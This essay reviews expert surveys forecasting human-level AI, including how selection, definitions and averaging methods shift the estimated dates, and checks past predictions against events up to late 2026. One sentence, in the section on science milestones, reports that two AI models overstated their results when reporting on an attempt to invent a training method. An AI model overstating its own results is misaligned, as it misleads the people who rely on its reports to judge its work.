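AI Impacts also split Kruel's interviewees into AGI researchers, whose median date was 2031, and other AI researchers, whose median was 2062. This result is more useful than the rest of the comparison because Kruel asked both groups much the same questions within about a year.

### Three circles of people

The statements and the interviews are not separate evidence, because Kruel's interviews are also in the collection. Muehlhauser sorted the 65 forecasts by where they came from:

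- 5 were from the earliest AI scientists, before 1971.
- 18 were from a close-knit group of futurists who had met on mailing lists in the 1990s.
- 23 were from Kruel's interviews.
- 19 were from other people.

Muehlhauser's page lists 29 in the last category, but that would make the total 75, not 65. If the number is 19 instead, the first three categories make up 46 of the 65, or 71%, which matches his "about 70%".

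The collection probably reflects who searched for the forecasts. MIRI hired the people who compiled it. MIRI had also created LessWrong, where most of Kruel's interviews appeared, and one of MIRI's founders, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had been active on one of the futurists' mailing lists. Muehlhauser thought that searchers with contacts in machine learning might have found a fairly different set of forecasts, and he came across several that the collection had missed.

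His count also weakens the evidence for the 18-year gap between the forecasts of AGI researchers and other AI researchers. If all 23 interview forecasts are among the 41 dated predictions since 2000, they make up more than half of that set, and the gap would largely reflect which people Kruel happened to write to.

### How many years could selection explain?

There are three estimates of how much earlier AGI researchers' dates were than those of other AI researchers:

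| Evidence | AGI researchers | Other AI researchers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-group survey, 2012–2013 | 2040 | 2050 | 10 years |
| Public statements since 2000 | 2033 | 2051 | 18 years |
| Kruel's interviews, 2011–2012 | 2031 | 2062 | 31 years |

The first is the most reliable, because Müller and Bostrom gave everyone the same definition and chose their groups by membership or citations. The other two overlap, and Kruel changed his wording between interviews. A reasonable estimate is therefore 10 to 20 years. Correcting by that much would move the median in the 2009 survey of AGI conference attendees from 2040 to between 2050 and 2060. Kruel's date of 2035 needs a smaller correction, since only about half of his interviewees worked on AGI.

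Even this correction assumes that the whole gap is bias. If AGI researchers gave earlier dates partly because they knew more, the correction should be smaller than the full 10 to 20 years. AI Impacts treats the gap between groups as the most that selection could explain, because the other likely causes, such as the planning fallacy, would also make AGI researchers' dates earlier. But their knowledge could instead make their dates later. If selection made the dates 20 years too early, and experience of how hard the problem is moved them 10 years later, the gap would be only 10 years.

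It is much harder to say whether AI researchers in general were too optimistic. AI Impacts thinks they probably were, and that predictions from surveys and statements taken together are too early "by roughly decades". The comparison with outsiders doesn't support an estimate like that. It rests mainly on the six "others" in the collection, whose median date is either 2062 or 2101. Bainbridge's contributors, few of whom worked in AI, gave 2085, but for a machine equivalent to the human brain. In the 2012–2013 survey, the mostly sceptical theorists gave a slightly earlier median date than the most-cited authors.

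A later poll supports the same conclusion. AI Impacts lists a 2017 survey by Walsh in which 200 AI experts gave a median 50% date of 2061, and 548 non-experts gave 2039. The non-experts may have been unusually keen on AI, but the result shows that people outside the field do not always expect a longer wait than experts do.

The 2050 median for AI researchers in 2013 could therefore still be too early because of who enters the field, but these data don't show by how much. To measure that, someone would have had to ask students to predict a date before they chose a career, then compare the answers of those who went into AI with those of students who did not.

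## Did the middle estimate stay the same when the surveys became large?

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) contains the most recent expert forecast with a date. Its median is 2050, the same year that the most-cited authors gave in 2013. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the institute surveyed a standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at up to five times the cost of the equivalent human labour.

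The 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. On that assumption, the experts' median estimates were a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. For someone with these views, the overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance is 50 ÷ 80, or 62.5%. That is halfway between the 50% estimate for 2050 and the 75% estimate for 2065, so the overall 50% date is about 2057. The institute also asked when more than half of the panel would *agree* that AGI exists, which might be some time after the first such system appears. A second group, forecasters with accurate track records, gave a slightly earlier conditional median of 2047.

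Two other recent surveys also polled large numbers of AI researchers. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers about their attitudes. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* announces the results of a 2024 survey. Its title adds that advanced AI will come "sooner than we thought", but the announcement gives no year for human-level AI. It also calls the survey the largest at the time, although the same page lists 2,778 respondents for 2023. The 2023 survey is therefore the latest large survey of AI researchers with a published estimate of when human-level AI will arrive, which was 2047.

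### The dates since 1972

AI Impacts has asked almost the same questions since 2016, and its surveys from 2016, 2022 and 2023 form the only long series of comparable results. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes the 2019 survey, which a separate team ran. The table compares these surveys with the earlier polls.

| Year | Respondents | 50% or middle date | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | 67 computer scientists | 2022 | 50 |
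| 2009 | 21 attendees of an AGI conference | 2040 | 31 |
| 2011 | 35 attendees of the Winter Intelligence conference | 2050 | 39 |
| 2012–2013 | 170 people in four groups | 2040 | About 28 |
| 2016 | 352 authors at two machine learning conferences | 2061 | 45 |
| 2019 | 296 authors at the same two conferences | 2059 | 40 |
| 2022 | 738 authors at the same two conferences | 2060 | 38 |
| 2023 | 2,778 authors at six publication venues | 2047 | 24 |
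| 2026 | The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel | 2050, if before 2100 | 24 |

The numbers of respondents are for the whole survey. AI Impacts kept the 2023 survey short by giving different people different questions, so only 1,714 of the 2,778 respondents got the question behind the 2047 date. *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022), a preliminary summary, first gave the 2022 result as 2059, or 37 years ahead.

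The AI Impacts catalogue lists two more surveys from this period. In Walsh's 2017 survey, AI experts gave 2061 and robotics experts gave 2065. Gruetzemacher's 2018 survey of 164 people at three conferences produced a 50% date of 2074. Four of the five surveys of AI researchers between 2016 and 2022 therefore produced a date between 2059 and 2061, even though their questions and methods differed.

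### Is human-level AI always the same number of years away?

The waits in the table range from 24 to 50 years, so the surveys as a whole don't fit the old joke that human-level AI is always twenty or thirty years away. If experts gave the same wait every time, the expected date would move one year later each year.

The AI Impacts series is the fairest test. If the middle estimate had stayed 45 years away, the 2022 survey would have given 2067 and the 2023 survey 2068. They actually gave 2060 and 2047, which are 7 and 21 years earlier.

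The median wait for human-level AI was about 40 years in surveys from 1972 to 2019, if we compare only computer scientists and AI researchers, and only medians of the dates they gave. In 1972 it was 42 to 50 years, depending on how one reads Michie's scale. In 2013 it was 37 years for both the Greek researchers and the most-cited authors. In 2016, the people who got a question in the old form gave a median of 40 years. The 2019 figure was also 40 years, though it only seems likely that this is a median of the same kind. These are only four observations, and nobody asked between 1972 and 2005. Among people at AGI conferences, the estimate was also steady but shorter, at about 30 years in 2009 and 28 in 2012.

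When the predicted date stays the same between surveys, it can mean that progress has matched expectations, though some take it as a sign that nobody has learned anything. Someone who expected human-level AI in 2061 would still say 2061 after six years of progress at the pace they expected. But someone who says it is forty years away in both 2013 and 2019 thinks either that the field made no net progress in those six years or that the remaining problem is harder than it looked.

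### A more demanding machine

The AI Impacts surveys kept Müller and Bostrom's abbreviation, HLMI, but raised the target from most professions to every task, and required "unaided machines" to do each one "better and more cheaply than human workers". AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) says the organisers changed the definition partly because they feared people had taken the old one to mean fairly low performance.

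Two instructions make the new standard slightly easier to meet. Respondents should ignore tasks for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and should consider whether machines could do the work, not whether anyone would adopt them. Even so, the new standard must push the date later if people apply the definitions consistently. A machine that does every task better and more cheaply than workers can almost certainly do most professions as well as a typical person, but a machine could meet that lower standard and still fail at many tasks.

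It is hard to say how many years the change added to the estimate, because the 2016 survey did not include the old definition. By AI Impacts' count, the old-form question in 2016 gave a 50% date of 2057. That was 17 years later than the pooled median of 2012–2013, but only seven years later than the median of the two groups of AI researchers in that survey. If opinion had not changed since 2013, the new definition and the new sample together added about seven years. If the definition alone added fifteen, researchers' estimates had moved about eight years earlier over the same period.

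Respondents also don't seem to apply the definitions very consistently. In 2016 the organisers asked other people, chosen at random, about the automation of particular jobs and then of all jobs. The median answers for a 50% chance were:

- 40 years for machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people
- 50 years for machines to do the job of an AI researcher better and more cheaply
- 90 years for machines to do all jobs better and more cheaply

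Since AI research consists of tasks, the first of these dates shouldn't be earlier than the second, or much earlier than the third. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the original paper on the survey, lists 100 years instead of 90 for all jobs in its table. People who were given a fixed number of years and asked for a probability gave even stranger answers. For 20 years ahead, their median probability was 10% for every task and 0.01% for all jobs.

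The gap persisted in 2023, when the forecast was 2047 for all tasks and 2116 for all jobs. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, don't know why, but they suggest it may be a framing effect, meaning that people answer differently when the same question is worded differently. They also point out that only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume no major disruption to science, and that the question about all jobs came after several about specific jobs, including surgeon and truck driver. Considering specific jobs first may have given people a better idea of what automating all jobs involves.

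If rewording "every task" as "all occupations" can move the date by about 50 to 70 years, changing "most professions" to "every task" could have had a much larger or smaller effect than its logic suggests. But that logic is still the best guide to the direction of the effect, and it implies later dates.

### Asking for years or for probabilities

In the early polls that collected three dates, respondents received fixed probabilities and gave a year for each. Half of the respondents to the AI Impacts surveys answered the same kind of question. The other half received fixed years and gave the probability that HLMI would exist by each one. The published headline dates combine the answers from both halves.

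The two forms of the question cover the same information but produce different answers. In 2016, the median respondent given fixed probabilities put a 50% chance on human-level AI within 40 years, but the median respondent given fixed years put the chance at only 30%. The fixed-years medians were 1% for 10 years and 10% for 20 years. A smooth curve close to these three points reaches 50% after about 56 to 61 years, so the form of the question changed the estimate by roughly 15 to 20 years.

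One possible explanation is that people give a low probability to something they find hard to imagine, but accept it more readily when they are given a 50% chance and asked only for the year. Nobody knows which form of the question reflects people's beliefs more accurately. Including the new form, which asks for a probability, makes the headline date later than it would have been with the old form alone.

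In 2023, Grace and colleagues found a wait of 17 years when the question fixed the probabilities and 34 years when it fixed the years. A 17-year wait from 2023 gives 2040, which is also the pooled median of the 2012–2013 survey, although the 2023 question described a more capable machine.

### A median date is not an average curve

The headline dates from surveys since 2016 are also often called medians. For example, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, describes both 2060 and 2047 as median estimates. But these dates are calculated differently from the earlier medians, and one step in the calculation can change the result by a large amount.

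Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fit a gamma distribution to each person's pairs, which gives a curve that starts at 0% today and climbs towards 100%. The curve has only two adjustable numbers, which control its shape and how fast it rises, so it usually passes near the three answers instead of exactly through them. They then average everyone's curves, year by year. The 50% date is the year in which this average reaches 50%.

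Averaging people's probabilities for each year can give a 50% date earlier or later than the median of their individual 50% dates. For example, suppose that three people have 50% dates of 2035, 2050 and 2090, so the median is 2050. If they think the probability of HLMI by 2050 is 80%, 50% and 5%, the average is 45%, and the average curve reaches 50% some time after 2050. If the person with the latest date gives 35% instead of 5%, the average is 55%, and the curve reaches 50% before 2050.

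Switching to average curves probably had only a small effect on the headline date in 2016. The medians from the two forms of the question imply waits of 40 years and about 58 years, whose midpoint is 49, while the average curve gave 45. This rough comparison suggests that the switch did not make the date later and may have brought it forward by a few years.

The effect on the 10% date is much clearer. If one person in ten is certain that HLMI will exist by 2027 and the other nine give it no chance by then, the average probability for 2027 is 10%, while the median is zero. In 2016 the average curve reached 10% in 2025, nine years ahead, but the median answer for the 10% date was 15 or 20 years ahead, depending on the form of the question.

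The 90% date moves in the opposite direction. If 15% of respondents see almost no chance of HLMI by 2150, the average for that year can't be much above 85%, even if everyone else is certain. This helps explain why the catalogue gives 90% dates of 2288 for 2022 and 2186 for 2023, while the old-form median in 2016 was 100 years, or about 2116.

The method also cannot represent the answer "never". Every gamma curve approaches 100% over time, so someone who thinks HLMI is impossible is still assigned a date, perhaps thousands of years away. Müller and Bostrom's medians excluded such people, whereas an average curve includes them as if they expected a very long wait.

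Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that fitting the curves and combining them both require judgment calls. These choices matter most for respondents who were given fixed years. Someone who gives 1%, 5% and 20% for the next 10, 20 and 50 years hasn't said when the chance will reach 50%, so that date depends on the shape of the curve the analyst chose. Different processing might also explain why the 2019 team's paper gives the 2016 survey's result as 2058, while AI Impacts gives 2061.

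The 10% dates illustrate the resulting confusion. The text of the AI Impacts catalogue puts them in the 2020s for surveys before 2016 and in the 2030s for later ones, apart from one date of 2046. But its table gives 2025 for the 2016 survey, 2029 for the 2022 survey and 2027 for the 2023 survey. Only the 2019 survey and the two expert groups in Walsh's survey have 10% dates in the 2030s.

The 10% date was later in the 2016 survey than in any of the early polls. The old-form median in 2016 was 15 years, or 2031, while the early medians fell between 2020 and 2028. The date seems to have hardly moved in the table because the AI Impacts dates there come from average curves, which aren't comparable with the early medians.

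The 2019 results probably belong with the medians. The catalogue gives 10%, 50% and 90% dates of 2039, 2059 and 2119, which are 20, 40 and 100 years after the survey. These look like typical round answers rather than points on an average curve, and they nearly match the 15, 40 and 100 years from the old-form question in 2016. If so, the 2059 in the table is close to 2061 only by coincidence, and the better comparison is 2057.

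### Different people

For its large surveys from 2016 on, AI Impacts invited everyone it could reach who had recently published at the chosen venues, so people from AGI conferences made up a smaller share of respondents than in 2012–2013. This change makes the large surveys' estimates later relative to the pooled 2040 estimate, but not relative to the 2050 estimate from the Greek researchers and the most-cited authors.

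Most people invited to the newer surveys did not respond. The response rate was 21% in 2016, 17% in 2022 and 15% in 2023, when AI Impacts wrote to around 20,000 people. By comparison, AI Impacts puts the rate for the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues at 4%. If the people who answered differ from those who did not, the estimates could have a large error, and a larger sample would not reduce it. AI Impacts looked up details of people who had not answered and found that those who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were 84% as likely to respond as the average invitee. Since this group expects HLMI earlier than others, a representative sample would probably have given a slightly earlier date than 2047.

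Forecasts differed greatly by where respondents had been undergraduates. In 2016, the average curve reached 50% after 30 years for those who had studied in Asia and after 74 years for those who had studied in North America. The overall date can therefore move when the mix of respondents changes, even if nobody changes their mind. If the share who had studied in Asia had been ten percentage points higher and the North American share ten points lower, the overall wait would have been very roughly four years shorter, a tenth of the 44-year gap between the groups.

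### Did opinion hold steady until 2022?

The simplest account is that researchers' expectations were stable until about 2022 and then moved sharply. The headline dates of 2061 and 2060 support this, as do the similar methods of the 2016 and 2022 surveys. According to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), almost all of the 2022 questions were identical to those of 2016, and both surveys drew on recent authors from the same two conferences. The 2019 team also found no significant change from 2016 and took this as a sign of stable forecasts.

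The other explanation is that several changes happened to cancel out. The best evidence for this comes from the 2019 survey, which included some people who had also answered in 2016. *Forecasting AI Progress* reports that these people's 50% date moved from 2062 to 2076. Their expected wait therefore grew from 46 to 57 years, while the survey's main result was still 2059.

A difference in definitions could explain the 17-year gap between the returning respondents and the main sample. For the main sample, the 2019 team loosened the definition to machines that can collectively do almost all economically relevant tasks. But the paper describes the returning respondents' forecast as one for "high-level" machine intelligence, its name for the stricter 2016 version. If the two groups did forecast different things, the main sample's easier target may have hidden a real move towards later dates. Or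 the returning respondents may have been untypical, since people who agree to answer the same survey twice are a small and self-selected group. Either way, it is hard to conclude from the 2059 estimate alone that opinion was stable from 2016 to 2019.

Answers to other questions also changed between 2016 and 2022. The date for the automation of all jobs moved 28 years later, from 2136 to 2164, while the date for all tasks moved one year earlier. Of the 18 specific tasks in the 2016 survey, 15 had later dates in the surveys of 2022 and 2023. Some of that delay is natural, because people who expect a task within a few years have to move the date when those years pass without it. But the changes suggest that researchers had not simply kept their old expectations.

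The fall between 2022 and 2023 is much harder to attribute to survey methods or chance. Both surveys used the same definition, questions and way of combining answers. Grace and colleagues found that people from the four added venues had similar opinions to those from the original two, so the new venues are unlikely to have caused the fall. Among people who got the question in its old form, the change was too large to be plausibly due to chance (p = 0.0001). Even the fixed-years form, which always produces later dates, gave a shorter wait in 2023 than the two forms together had given in 2022.

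The estimates for tasks and for jobs also fell by similar proportions this time. The estimated wait for machines that can do every task fell from 38 to 24 years (37%), and the estimated wait for the automation of all jobs fell from 142 to 93 years (35%). A third measure extrapolated from respondents' estimates of past progress in their own areas, as Hanson had done. It gave a median of 19 more years, not far from the 24 years given by the direct question about tasks.

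It is less clear what people had learned in those fifteen months. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, followed by two widely signed open letters about the dangers of AI. Yet the predicted dates for 32 specific tasks moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later. Researchers may have concluded that general systems would soon be able to do many things nobody had listed. They may also have been influenced by the public mood, which would affect predictions of a vague and distant event more than predictions of a concrete one such as folding laundry. The survey can't separate these explanations, though both involve a real change in what people were willing to predict.

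The first account is therefore right about 2023 and only partly right about the years before. The main estimate stayed the same from 2016 to 2022, but related answers moved later. We can't identify any trend between the 2012–2013 polls and the 2016 survey, because the stricter definition, the fixed-years question and the smaller role of AGI enthusiasts all made the 2016 estimate later. Together they could account for the whole move from 2040 to 2061. They could also account for more than that, in which case researchers had already become more optimistic by 2016.

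The 2026 panel's estimate doesn't continue the drop seen in 2023. Its overall 50% date is about 2057, ten years later than the last large survey's 2047, even though the panel was asked about a machine that only needs to do non-physical work, which should arrive sooner than one that can do everything. Its members include economists and policy researchers, who may be more cautious than people who publish at AI conferences, and they had to predict when a majority of the panel would be convinced. A new AI Impacts survey would better show whether AI researchers have changed their estimates again.

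## How have the early forecasts fared by the end of 2026?

Some of the dates from the early polls have passed, so we can check them against events instead of later opinions. Most of the forecasts aren't due yet. If someone predicted a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2040, we can't judge that forecast in 2026, and it will be hard to judge even in 2041, because either outcome is consistent with a 50% chance.

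We learn only slightly more from a 10% date that has passed. In the 2012–2013 survey, the pooled median 10% date for HLMI was 2022. Suppose one respondent gave HLMI a 10% chance of existing by 2022 and another gave it 50%. The first then thought its absence 90% likely and the second 50%, so if HLMI did not exist by that date, the evidence favours the first respondent's view by 1.8 to 1. This is weak evidence, and the number of respondents, 170, doesn't make it stronger, since they were all predicting the same event.

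Other forecasts were too vague to be proven wrong by the end of 2026. Muehlhauser quotes John McCarthy as estimating in 1977 that the remaining work would take "five to 500 years", which can't be proven wrong before 2477. In 1961 Marvin Minsky wrote that machines may surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". Minsky died in 2016, but his forecast wasn't strictly wrong, because he said only that this may happen.

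Two forecasts by the British mathematician I. J. Good did not come true. In 1962 he guessed that an explosive growth in machine intelligence would come in 1978. In 1970 he predicted a machine far more intelligent than any person for about 1994, give or take ten years.

### Michie's respondents after 54 years

The 27% of Michie's respondents who said 20 years or less, about 18 of the 67, were also wrong under any definition of "adult human level". Their forecasts ran out in 1992, when the most useful AI programs could still each do only one narrow task.

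The 32% who chose 50 years predicted human-level AI by 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. It could write essays and short programs on almost any subject, but it invented facts, and a person had to check nearly all its work. Few people would have trusted it with an ordinary adult's job. The 42% who said "more than 50 years" were therefore right that human-level AI would not arrive by 2022.

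Even so, the 50-year answer has proved much more accurate than the 20-year one. Much of what Michie's respondents would have regarded as adult intelligence appeared in machines within a few years of 2022, so those who said 20 years were at least three decades too early. Some who said 50 may have expected to wait 55 or 60 years, since Michie offered no higher number. The largest group will also look less impressive if human-level AI arrives soon, because that group includes anyone who expected to wait for centuries.

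### Machines that people could order from a catalogue

Forecasts about products are easier to check. *Intelligent machines are on the way* (Firschein et al., IEEE Spectrum, 1974) gave the dates by which 41 AI experts expected prototypes of particular machines. Participants at a separate workshop thought all the machines pictured in the article would probably be available within 15 years, or by 1989. The table compares two of these machines with two items from the 1964 RAND study.

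| Forecast | Expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| RAND: automatic translation with correct grammar | 1974–1979 | Google began using neural networks for translation in 2016, which made it much more fluent |
| RAND: widespread robots for household work and refuse collection | 1979–1990 | Robot vacuum cleaners are common, but robots that do general housework are not |
| Firschein: a typewriter that takes dictation as accurately as a human typist | Mid-1980s | Microsoft matched professional transcribers on recorded telephone calls in 2016 |
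| Firschein: a machine that learns new games as a human opponent would | By 1980 | DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go from their rules in 2017 |

Three of the four came 30 to 40 years late, and the household robots have still not arrived. The delays depend partly on how strictly one reads the descriptions. Software that could take dictation at normal speed went on sale in 1997, only about 12 years after the expected prototype, but it made far more mistakes than a typist. AlphaZero learned by playing millions of games against itself, which is not how people are taught to play, so a strict reader would give a date later than 2017.

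The experts' forecasts were more accurate when a similar system already worked. They expected industrial robots with hand-eye coordination by about 1980, and General Motors was using camera-guided robots in a foundry by the early 1980s. In 1974, General Motors' research laboratory had already shown a system that used vision to line up a wheel with the studs on a hub. By contrast, the best speech systems of 1974 could recognise only 50 to 100 words, spoken one at a time.

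Firschein and colleagues knew that people tend to overestimate what is possible soon and underestimate what is possible later. They also repeated a critic's comparison of AI researchers to a man who climbs a tree and thinks he has made progress toward reaching the Moon. The next four decades largely proved the critic right about translation and dictation.

### Have machines passed the Turing test?

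In the 2009 survey of AGI conference attendees, the median date by which respondents gave AI a 50% chance of passing the Turing test was 2040. For *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran what most people regard as the standard version of the test. An interrogator exchanged text messages with a person and a machine at the same time for up to five minutes, then decided which was the person. The players were 126 psychology students and 158 online workers, and the results cover 1,023 games.

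| Machine | Share of games in which interrogators took it for the person |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, playing a character | 73% |
| LLaMa 3.1, playing a character | 56% |
| LLaMa 3.1, with minimal instructions | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, with minimal instructions | 36% |
| ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s | 23% |
| GPT-4o, with minimal instructions | 21% |

Interrogators chose GPT-4.5 over a real person in nearly three-quarters of games. If they had been guessing, every machine would have scored about 50%. They were not just careless either, since they rejected ELIZA in more than three-quarters of games.

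GPT-4.5 was told to play a shy 19-year-old who liked video games, used slang and mostly answered in fewer than five words. The instructions also said that this teenager did not know much about the world and shouldn't pretend to. GPT-4.5 therefore passed partly by concealing its knowledge, which one respondent in 2009 had said a capable machine would have to do. Interrogators who judged someone human for not knowing something were among the most accurate.

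The typical five-minute game had only eight messages, whereas Goertzel's team had told respondents who asked that they should imagine an hour-long conversation. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, removed the time limit in a Finnish version. Each judge wrote questions, saw one answer from a person and one from ChatGPT 5.2, and decided which was the person after at least three rounds. The games took between 30 and 100 minutes.

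Segersven and Henttonen predicted that the machine would fail, because there is much less Finnish than English text to train on and everyday Finnish differs a lot from the written language. But only 17 of the 36 final judgements were correct; 16 were wrong and 3 undecided. Many judges treated colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human writer, and those who relied on language were wrong more often than right.

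This is good but inconclusive evidence that the 2025 result did not depend on the time limit. With 36 judgements, the true share of correct answers could plausibly be above 60%. The judges also asked only about five questions each, far fewer than would fit in an hour of conversation.

Judges still identify machines more often in speech than in writing. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), a test of systems that listen and talk, human judges classified about 73% of the dialogues correctly. However, respondents to the 2009 survey don't seem to have required speech, and the usual test is in writing.

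Researchers have started looking for harder tests. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) tested whether a machine could convince someone's friends and colleagues that it was that person. Their system, which drew on ten years of one author's messages, beat human impersonators in 7 of 10 rounds and lost to the real author in 13 of 20, though both results could easily be chance.

If the five-minute written version of the Turing test counts, machines passed in 2025, 15 years before the median 50% date. That should not have greatly surprised the group, because nine of the 21 respondents had given a best estimate of ten to twenty years, or 2019 to 2029. If the probability rises in a straight line from the median 10% date of 2020 to the 50% date of 2040, a typical respondent would have given about a 20% chance of success by 2025.

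One respondent had imagined judges with expert knowledge of psychiatry, the brain and AI, a condition that may still be unmet. Jones and Bergen found no group of interrogators that was consistently better at spotting machines, but they did not recruit specialists and suggested that a study should.

Wellyanto and colleagues point out that Alan Turing's well-known figures of five minutes and 70% were a prediction for around the year 2000. He expected that, by then, the average interrogator would identify the machine correctly no more than 70% of the time after five minutes of questions. In 2025, interrogators were right in only 27% of their games against GPT-4.5, but that was 25 years after Turing's date.

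### School exams and great science

Language models could do a third-grader's written work by 2023 at the latest. GPT-4 scored 92% on a standard set of multi-step school maths problems, according to OpenAI's technical report from March 2023. The experts' median date for a 50% chance of reaching the third-grade milestone was 2030, so machines were about seven years early.

This holds only if the milestone meant passing an exam. Goertzel and colleagues described it as "solving problems as well as a third grade elementary school student", and a nine-year-old can also solve problems outside an exam, such as finding a lost shoe or learning a playground game by watching. Better language processing was enough to pass the exam, as one of their respondents had warned.

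The median date by which respondents gave AI a 50% chance of doing Nobel-quality science was 2045. In 2026 AI systems solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. On 8 September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and carries a million-dollar prize. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, but OpenAI denies having seen that work.

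A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with AI, appeared in November. Armstrong and Sotala had used the hypothesis as their example of a problem whose solution date could not be predicted. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), an analysis on LessWrong, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, more than from 1992 to 2025.

Mathematics has no Nobel prize, but work of this kind would earn a person the field's highest honours. On that reading, machines reached the milestone 19 years before the median date. The case is weaker for the sciences that have a Nobel prize. In *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra correctly solved 49 of 50 unpublished calculations in theoretical physics. A typical calculation would take a world expert about a day or less. But someone had already decided what to calculate, whereas Nobel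 prizes often reward people for finding the right question or for years of experiments.

Machines do less well when they must find and test the idea themselves. Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) describes two models' attempts to invent an AI training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. One achieved 15% of the human method's gain and the other 2%, and both overstated their results in their reports. Newer models did better, but they already knew of the method. The science milestone is therefore met in mathematics but still open in much of the rest of science.

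### Does HLMI exist in December 2026?

The best argument that machines can already do most human professions as well as a typical human comes from computer work. AI agents often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. AI's failure to match the best researchers is not a strong objection, because the comparison is with a typical person in the profession.

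Most people still have their jobs, but this is not a strong objection either, because the definition is about what machines can do. Employers may take years to use them or may find them too expensive.

Physical work is a much stronger objection. *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?* (Dingel and Neiman, 2020) estimated that 37% of US jobs could be done entirely from home, which is a rough measure of the share of people who could do all their work through a computer. A machine that did all of those jobs perfectly would still fall well short of doing most jobs, because it could not cook, nurse, clean or lay bricks.

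Driving is the physical occupation in which machines have come furthest. The RAND panel expected automated highways and self-steering cars between 1990 and 2010. By November 2026 Waymo's driverless cars were giving more than half a million rides a week. The company found that they had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). That month California barred them from freeways after several drove into a section closed for construction, and Waymo paused its driverless freeway rides nationwide. The cars still run on city streets, but currently not on the highways that RAND's experts had in mind.

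Michie would probably not have been surprised. A closed road is much the same problem as the blocked staircase in his example of a trip to the tobacconist. He thought people underestimate tasks like finding one's way around or assembling things by hand and eye because there are no human amateurs at them, since a lifetime of unnoticed practice makes everyone a "Grandmaster".

It also remains doubtful whether AI can do some office work. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026), agents did all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, but the researchers who had originally worked on those questions rejected both results. Research is an extreme case, but many ordinary jobs also involve months of decisions that nobody marks right or wrong. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm"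 between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones.

HLMI does not exist yet if "most human professions" includes physical ones, and nothing in Müller and Bostrom's wording excludes them. If the phrase covers only professions practised at a computer, reasonable people could disagree about whether HLMI exists, and a respondent who read it that way may already consider the forecast fulfilled.

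The survey's medians are compatible with HLMI either having arrived by the end of 2026 or not. The pooled median dates were 2022 for a 10% chance and 2040 for a 50% chance. If the probability rose in a straight line between them, the chance of HLMI by 2026 was roughly 19%. For the most-cited authors, whose dates were 2024 and 2050, it was about 13%. Most respondents expected HLMI after 2026, but its arrival by then would not be absurdly early.

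### Wrong about the dates, the order or the meaning?

Some forecast dates were too early and others too late. Experts in the 1960s and 1970s expected translation and dictation machines decades before they arrived. The median dates from the AGI researchers surveyed in 2009 were too late by about 7 years for written school exams, 15 years for the five-minute Turing test and 19 years for prize-worthy mathematics, even though these researchers have a reputation for optimism.

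Machines reached the written versions of the three milestones in 2023, 2025 and 2026, in the same order as the respondents' median forecasts. The respondents had spread the milestones over 15 years, but machines reached them all in about three years. Respondents who expected great science to come before the Turing test could still be right if the test requires a long interrogation by experts.

The RAND panel's order was less accurate, since it expected household robots before a machine that could score above 150 on an IQ test. In 2026 no robot can run a household. Language models can at least take such a test, though they may have seen similar questions in training. Gordon and Helmer themselves seem to have been unsure, because their sketch of the year 2100 still lists household robots as yet to come.

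The most serious mistake was to expect that a machine that reached one milestone would have other human abilities too. Chess programs surpassed people but couldn't do anything else. The expectation was natural, because a person who plays chess brilliantly, translates well or proves hard theorems can also do everyday tasks such as shopping. Muehlhauser quotes a history of the field according to which the first AI researchers believed that understanding great chess would reveal the core of human intellectual behaviour.

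People made a similar mistake about language. Firschein and colleagues wrote in IEEE Spectrum that a computer could not even divide speech into words without knowledge of the language's structure and often its meaning. Dictation programs later did so mainly by learning which sounds and words tend to go together. Michie was sure that only systems with a large store of knowledge could translate. He may have been right that translation requires knowledge, but the networks that eventually translated learned it from huge amounts of text, and nobody had to write it down for them first.

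The Turing test was the most important stand-in for human-level AI, because AI Impacts' catalogue uses the dates forecast for it in 2009 as dates for human-level AI. Jones and Bergen, who found that machines pass the test, call it a test of humanlikeness and not a direct test of intelligence. Only 12% of their interrogators asked the kind of chess or mathematics questions that Turing had imagined, while most made small talk.

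Müller and Bostrom's definition mostly avoids this problem because it requires machines to do the work itself, rather than show a sign that they could. So HLMI can still be missing, or at least disputed, after machines have passed the written exams and the conversation test and solved some of the hardest problems in mathematics.
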